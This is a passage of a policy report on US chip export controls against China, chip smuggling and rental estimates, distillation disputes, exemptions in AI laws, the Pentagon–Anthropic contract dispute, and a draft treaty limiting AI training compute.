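| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips abroad; licences for five more countries; stricter checks on chip factories |

The H200 decision was a large concession on paper, though buyers need approval, the US government takes 25%, and the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites researchers who calculated that the rule could allow almost a million H200s into China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. This may be partly because Beijing has told its AI laboratories to rely less on foreign chips.

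Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write that restriction into law for at least 18 months.

### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have said for years that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute.

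More such statements came after the new rule of November 2026. Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for non-paying users.

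These companies have some interest in blaming Washington for their delays, and chips and memory are scarce everywhere. But a shortage is unflattering to admit to investors, and independent estimates of the companies' compute also suggest one.

The shares in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, imply that at the end of 2025 China held computing capacity equivalent to about 2 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. That was about 9% of the world's total of some 22 million. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its data centre revenue in China. If China had kept even a 20% share of the world's compute, it would have had the equivalent of about 4.4 million H100s, so the controls may have cut its compute by more than half. The comparison is rough, because revenue doesn't directly measure compute and the American spending boom would have shrunk China's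 share anyway.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in compute. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind. Percentages on public tests can understate a lead, since models bunch near the top score. On the joint British and American test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models.

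A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute can trail by only months because methods improve so quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If the laboratory learns each new method as soon as anyone does, it matches its rival's present model in about two years at the slowest of these rates and about seven months at the fastest. Chip controls therefore delay Chinese models without keeping any particular ability out of reach for long. They also limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve, neither of which the lag measures.

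In the worked example's terms, the controls raise *e*, the cut in the other side's own work, while *r*, the cut in output at home, stays close to zero. American laboratories can still buy all the chips they can afford. Nvidia and American toolmakers lose sales, but they are not doing the AI research that the asymmetry argument is meant to protect.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers leave no reliable records, so the group based its estimate on evidence from both ends of the trade.

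To estimate smuggling from the export side, Epoch AI listed cases from indictments and news investigations, adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, and then scaled up the total to include undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. If investigators had found smuggled chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s (an invented figure), a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, while a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion.

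It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely volume each sold. Wall Street Journal reporters had found more than 70 distributors, and New York Times reporters had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. The volumes are far less certain, ranging from about 200 chips a year for a small dealer to 12,000 for a large one. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

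| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS model of Chinese dealers.

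The total for known cases is also uncertain. It is about 282,000 H100 equivalents, but roughly nine tenths of that comes from two cases on which no court has ruled. One involves servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer. The other involves about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Nvidia later said that it had located "substantially" all of them. Without Megaspeed, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China, which is one reason its range is so wide.

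Even at the central estimate of smuggling, the controls had a large effect. On the rough figures above, China would have had about 4.4 million H100 equivalents without controls and 1.3 million with controls that nobody evaded. Smuggling added 660,000, or about a fifth of the 3.1 million difference.

### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. The indictment alleges that employees sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Singapore is prosecuting the head of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, who has pleaded not guilty. Cases that ended in admissions of guilt have been much smaller. A plea agreement involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia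 AI chip probes* reports more charges, including some against a Chinese national over 917 servers.

Companies with assets in the United States face heavy fines. In the year to May 2026, the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for smuggling chip technology to China, Fortune (2026) reported. Applied Materials received the largest penalty, $252 million, which was twice the value of the tools it had shipped through a Korean subsidiary. If a chip sells in China for 50% above its normal price and the authorities catch a quarter of shipments, a fine of twice the chip's value cancels the smuggler's expected gain, unless the smuggler is a shell company with no money to pay it.

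Megaspeed's history shows how quickly such a company can appear. In October 2023 the United States blocked sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. According to McGuire, Megaspeed passed to a new Singaporean owner about three weeks later, and Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider four days after that. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia had stopped selling to it that June, but other suppliers had not, and $787 million of Nvidia chips still arrived, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling.

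Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that he had seen no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first such admission. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the law. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive. The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but does not narrow the estimates of its scale.

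McGuire also describes a gap that does not involve smuggling, because American rules do not stop Nvidia's customers from selling chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. One of them, Aivres, is an affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the American trade blacklist and was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not possess by renting servers in Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as the owner of the chips was not Chinese. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba in this way. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

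The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about such rentals at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had already taken effect, on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

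Chip rental is in some ways easier to police than smuggling. The chips stay in a known building, and their lawful owner has a reason to comply because it wants to buy the next generation and could be cut off. But it is hard to know who the customer is, since a Chinese laboratory can rent through a company registered elsewhere.

The new rule also burdens people who have broken no law. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government considers the risk of diversion there too high. Shipments to companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports, but shipments to a Brazilian hospital group or a Malaysian university need a licence even if the buyer would keep the chips.

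### An army needs fewer chips than a laboratory

American officials justify the controls mainly by citing the danger that China's armed forces will use advanced AI. Yet Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train and only a few to run. An army that runs models trained by others can manage with a small supply of chips, and small quantities are the easiest to smuggle.

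Procurement records support this. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to model radar and infrared signatures with help from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and institutes, most with ties to the state and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. If the United States had stopped 99% of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, the remaining 6,600 H100 equivalents would still have filled more than 400 orders for sixteen chips, but would not have been enough for one training cluster of 10,000.

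The largest study of this kind, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The A100, banned since October 2022, appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. The National University of Defense Technology awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 machines. The military's logistics branch paid for time on chips in a commercial data centre inside China, which involves no shipment for customs officers to intercept.

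WireScreen concludes that the controls caused real difficulty, including failed tenders and a shortage of suppliers, but did not cut off the military. The report's title slightly overstates the evidence. The Wire China points out that the records show what military units asked for, but not whether restricted chips reached them.

A control aimed only at the Chinese army would have been simpler to justify but probably impossible to enforce. In 2022, before the October controls, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 24 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. The army often bought from civilian companies and universities, which could lawfully import the chips. CSET therefore recommended rules based on what a chip can do rather than who buys it. Many organisations could act as middlemen. A later CSET study counted 1,560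 that had won military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*.

The United States adopted rules based on chip performance, which fall most heavily on civilian laboratories. This is close to the burden claim, except that the people burdened live in the country the rules are aimed at. They include DeepSeek's free users and researchers with no connection to the army.

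McFaul and Bresnick, who also work at CSET, reply that the controls reach the military by burdening civilian laboratories. Commercial companies train China's best models, and the army has asked for systems built on them for drone control, cyberattack and propaganda. If those companies slow down, the army will eventually have weaker models to use. This is the spillover argument applied inside China, with the army in place of a covert programme. It holds only for future models, since the army can keep using open-weight models that have already been released. McFaul and Bresnick also acknowledge that public tenders cannot show how much the army uses American chips, and Huang has argued that the army would not trust those chips.

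Nobody can apply the same pressure to the American armed forces, because the companies that control the supply of chips are American or based in countries that depend on the United States for their defence. Control of the supply can therefore slow a Chinese military programme but not an American one.

### Published methods and copied answers

Chip controls cannot stop ideas from spreading. Chinese laboratories read American papers and publish many of their own, which American laboratories read. Another channel is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own weaker model to give similar ones. This saves compute because the weaker model does not have to discover good reasoning by trial and error.

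OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the reasoning model R1 that September, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it had collected might contain some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed roughly 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

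Critics reply that distillation is a standard technique, and that American companies trained their own models on books and websites without asking the owners. The complaint of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't address how much the copying helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Distillation at this scale cannot replace the main stage of training, but it can improve a model a good deal at the end. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach smaller models to reason. Compared with that number, the activity attributed to DeepSeek was modest, while the figures for Moonshot and MiniMax were large.

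American companies have begun blocking accounts to limit distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the pressure from both these blocks and the chip controls. Limiting distillation reduces spillover without slowing American research much, the combination that widened the lead most in the worked example. But it also hinders cooperative researchers. Some companies now show only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to make copying harder, and outside scientists who study how models reason lose access to the full version.

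Export controls on chips and limits on distillation are each weaker without the other. Scarce chips make distillation more attractive to Chinese laboratories, and if they could copy freely, they would need less compute to keep up. Limits on distillation would matter less if they had unlimited compute, because they would have less need to copy.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

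The most common objection to the controls is that they will end China's dependence on foreign chips, without which they can't work. Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to accept worse ones from Huawei. If they can't buy them, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who learn to write software for its products. Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest rule to restrict supply in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

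Chinese output is growing from a low base. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 (an estimate it called conservative), 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The developer Zhipu already reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. But Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a forecast that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, providing less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. More wafers will not help if SMIC's older lithography machines produce many defective chips or Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

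Some of Huawei's earlier output also drew on a stock of processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan and Huawei had obtained through an intermediary. The November 2026 rule gives foreign factories fewer ways to treat such orders as legitimate.

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. It has continued to favour domestic chips even when Washington relaxed the controls, and it restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025. This may mean that the controls make little difference to Chinese ambitions, or that they convinced Beijing it could never again rely on American suppliers, so relaxing them came too late. Both explanations may be partly true. The controls have almost certainly made Chinese AI companies more willing to buy from Huawei.

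The objection is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines that make them. Chip controls create a market for Huawei in China, but controls on lithography machines limit how well Huawei can supply it. McGuire also expects the MATCH Act to pass this year, which would ban sales to China of ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC needs these to make its best chips. China would then have to replace the machines as well as the chips, and it has not yet produced a commercial extreme ultraviolet machine.

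Smuggling may do more lasting damage to the chokepoint than Huawei does. Barnett points out that smuggled chips lack the formal records that would help governments find them later. If China and the United States ever agreed to limit AI training, inspectors could start from sales records for most of the world's chips, but there may be none for several hundred thousand of the chips in China.

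## Who is exempt from the AI laws now in force

Domestic AI laws exempt armies and intelligence agencies, so a defence ministry that trains a dangerous model in secret usually breaks none of them. These laws also exempt most university research.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI mainly as a product. Most of its duties begin when a company supplies a system or model in the EU, for money or free of charge. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as of July 2026, includes the full list of exclusions in Article 2.

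Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. But if an intelligence agency shares a system with the police, the Act applies when the police use it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The exclusion covers only systems and does not mention general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products. A company that sells such a model to the public therefore still has duties under the Act, even if an army is one of its customers.

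Two other exclusions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development before release, except tests in real-world conditions. A university group that builds a model for a paper has no obligations under the Act, but it may lose the exemption if it also licenses the model to a hospital. It is less clear how the Act applies to a company that never releases a system but uses it for its own work, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

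The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can add models trained with less. The developer must test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, these duties start with the main training run, so the Act covers some work on the largest models before release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

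The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far above the computation used in ordinary academic work. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a university with 100 of them would need about eight years to reach it. Renting the chips for that long at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules were due to apply in August 2026 but, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into other products. The amendment also extended some concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments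 Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the European threshold. Training one would cost about $140 million at the same rental price. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

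Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This is the closest the law comes to regulating research before release. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service meant partly for researchers.

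SB 53 does not regulate the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it directly conflicts with a federal contract. A state could not regulate the Pentagon's own laboratories in any case.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The first version covered models costing more than $100 million in compute and expressly exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and two tiers of developer, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations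 (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

### A treaty, Chinese rules and a voluntary framework

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities should still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides whether to apply the convention directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way.

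China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Universities, research institutes and companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. Army laboratories do not offer chatbots to the public, so they are exempt without a separate military provision.

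The United States has no comparable federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the framework would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order ruled out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

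The test that decides which models the framework covers is classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists the NSA among the three bodies responsible for the test. The NSA also has its own AI research, which is exempt.

### Who each law covers

| Actor | EU AI Act | California and New York | Council of Europe convention | China's 2023 rules | US framework of June 2026 |
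|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Exempt for pure research and most work before release | Far below the compute threshold | Mostly exempt before release | Exempt unless it serves the public | Voluntary |
| Start-up | Covered when it releases a product, with some concessions | Covered only above 10^26 operations, with fewer duties | Depends on its government | Covered if it serves the public | Voluntary |
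| Frontier company | Covered, with the strictest model duties | Covered, with the full duties | Depends on its government | Covered if it serves the public | Voluntary |
| Defence ministry | Exempt for defence | Outside state law | Exempt for defence | Exempt unless it serves the public | Not covered |
| Intelligence agency | Exempt for national security | Outside state law | Exempt if its government chooses | Exempt unless it serves the public | Not covered; the NSA helps set the threshold |
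| Criminal | Covered on paper in some cases | Covered only if a frontier developer | Depends on national law | Covered on paper if serving the public | Not covered; other parts of the order call for prosecutions |

Legislators exempted governments from these laws, so governments don't need to break them to avoid their restrictions. Only new legislation could hold defence laboratories to the standards that companies must meet.

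Most open, law-abiding researchers have few or no duties under these laws, so the burden claim is true here, but more narrowly than critics usually state it. The heaviest duties fall on a small number of very large companies and consist mainly of testing, documents and reports. None of the laws sets a ceiling on training. In the terms of the worked example, the cut in cooperative output (*r*) is probably small. The proposed US ban on superintelligence would differ from these laws by forbidding some research outright.

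The laws affect criminals mostly through the companies whose models criminals use. The AI Act applies to a business that uses a system for a banned purpose, but its definition of a user excludes anyone engaged in "a personal non-professional activity". A man who makes fake sexual images of a neighbour at home may therefore not break the Act, though he may well break criminal law. The American order also relies on existing criminal law. It directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

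Compute thresholds can also miss models that are useful to criminals. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. DeepSeek's open-weight V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Lower thresholds would cover such models, but also more start-ups and research groups.

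### Compliance costs and the fight over SB 1047

The EU admits in its 2026 amendment that the AI Act has caused a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which left companies preparing for rules whose details did not yet exist. This evidence concerns high-risk products more than research.

When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that the system met the rules would add another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study estimated the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, which a start-up with one product cannot spread over many products as a large company can. These figures were forecasts and do not cover general-purpose models.

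Safety paperwork costs a frontier company little compared with training. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each a year (invented figures) would cost $3 million, about 2% of a $140 million training run. Delay could cost more if a company held back a finished model while it completed its tests. There is no good public measurement of how much delay SB 53 or the AI Act has caused.

Some European developers have lost access to models. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gives people who live in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta had earlier blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment for a similar decision, although its main concern seems to have been data protection law, not the AI Act. The restriction affected developers who comply with licences, but criminals could ignore it and download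 a copy.

The most detailed objections concern a law that never took effect. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, as well as expensive modifications of such models. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, have outside auditors check their compliance and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued them if they failed.

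Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source developers and universities. Companies might stop publishing their models if they could be liable for what others did with them. Academics who could never afford to train such models would then have nothing comparable to study. In response to critics, legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and excluded modifications that cost less than $10 million.

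Li's point about open-weight models is stronger than the claim that SB 1047 would have regulated universities, because hardly any university could have reached its thresholds. A rule on large companies can still deprive academics of published models they rely on. But the same models also help criminals, and a legislator cannot preserve full access for researchers while cutting it off for everyone else.

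Supporters, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thought the requirements modest for such powerful systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He mentioned innovation but also objected that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a compute threshold but relied on disclosure and dropped the shutdown duty. The objections to SB 1047, like those to the first American draft on hacking tools, were predictions based on researchers' fears and are not evidence of actual losses.

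### Why governments exempt themselves

The EU AI Act excludes military uses partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which limits the EU's power to regulate it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the official explanation, which also cites public international law as a more appropriate framework for military AI. These reasons do not explain why national parliaments have passed so few equivalent laws. International law restricts how armies use weapons, and many states have to review whether a new weapon is lawful, but it does not require a defence ministry to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or act outside its operators' control.

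Governments also have practical reasons for exempting military AI. An enemy could learn from published safety reports what a system can do and how to defeat it, and a state that restrained its own army could not be sure that its rivals would do the same. The second reason is the asymmetry argument applied to armies instead of companies. The research exemptions have the less controversial purpose of protecting scientific freedom and avoiding regulation of projects that may never become products.

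### Oversight of secret programmes

Exempt programmes do have some oversight. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency. In October 2024, a framework issued with President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing people from critical steps in the president's decisions on nuclear weapons and required them to list their high-impact uses of AI. But the executive makes these rules for itself, and a later administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

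Congress supervises US military and intelligence AI programmes through its armed services and intelligence committees, which hold classified hearings and influence budgets. The defence secretary can waive the normal reports for the most sensitive defence programmes and inform only the senior members of the relevant committees. In China, the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no independent legislature or court reviews their AI projects.

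Secrecy weakens this supervision even when officials are honest. A legislator who hears something worrying in a classified briefing usually cannot consult an outside expert or tell the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be angry if they knew how the government had secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act, but he could not say what that interpretation was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's mass collection of telephone records.

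AI is also hard to oversee because few legislators or their staff can judge a safety test themselves. When a company publishes its results, rival companies and academics can look for mistakes, but the overseers of a classified model may have to rely on the assessment of the agency that wants to use it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can still set their own limits where the exemptions apply, but a 2026 dispute showed how fragile those limits are. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company let them use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as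 purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used its model.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency powers to make it provide its models without the limits.

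After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

The courts have disagreed about the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

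On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation under a broader procurement law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and could thereby limit what the military can do with it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely, but by 20 November the court had not decided whether to grant one.

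The dispute supports part of the asymmetry argument. Anthropic lost business by restraining itself, while the Pentagon kept its freedom and could turn to suppliers that accepted its terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But Lin found that his department kept negotiating after the ban and that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Claude was evidently not easy to replace, which gave Anthropic some influence over a programme that no AI law covers. If all the leading suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have found it harder to refuse them.

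The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* raises a serious objection to letting companies have that influence. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The public also cannot vote out a company that relaxes its limits, and Anthropic had already relaxed most of its own. Congress could answer both objections by writing limits into law, which would apply to every supplier and to models the military trains itself.

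## A ban on superintelligence and the secret projects it would have to find

Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require tests and reports from AI companies but leave them free to train larger models. Two recent proposals would forbid some research to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The asymmetry argument is strongest against such a ban, because companies and universities that obeyed would have to stop that research, and a single covert programme that continued it might overtake them all.

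### The draft agreement

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

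The paper accepts the asymmetry argument against a ban in one country. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, another developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a coalition of nearly every state, led by the United States and China, that would use export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage or other disruption against projects outside it.

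The treaty would limit both training and hardware, and it measures hardware in H100 equivalents.

| Activity or equipment | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved methods only |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions |
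| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Cluster of up to 16 H100 equivalents | May stay outside monitored buildings |
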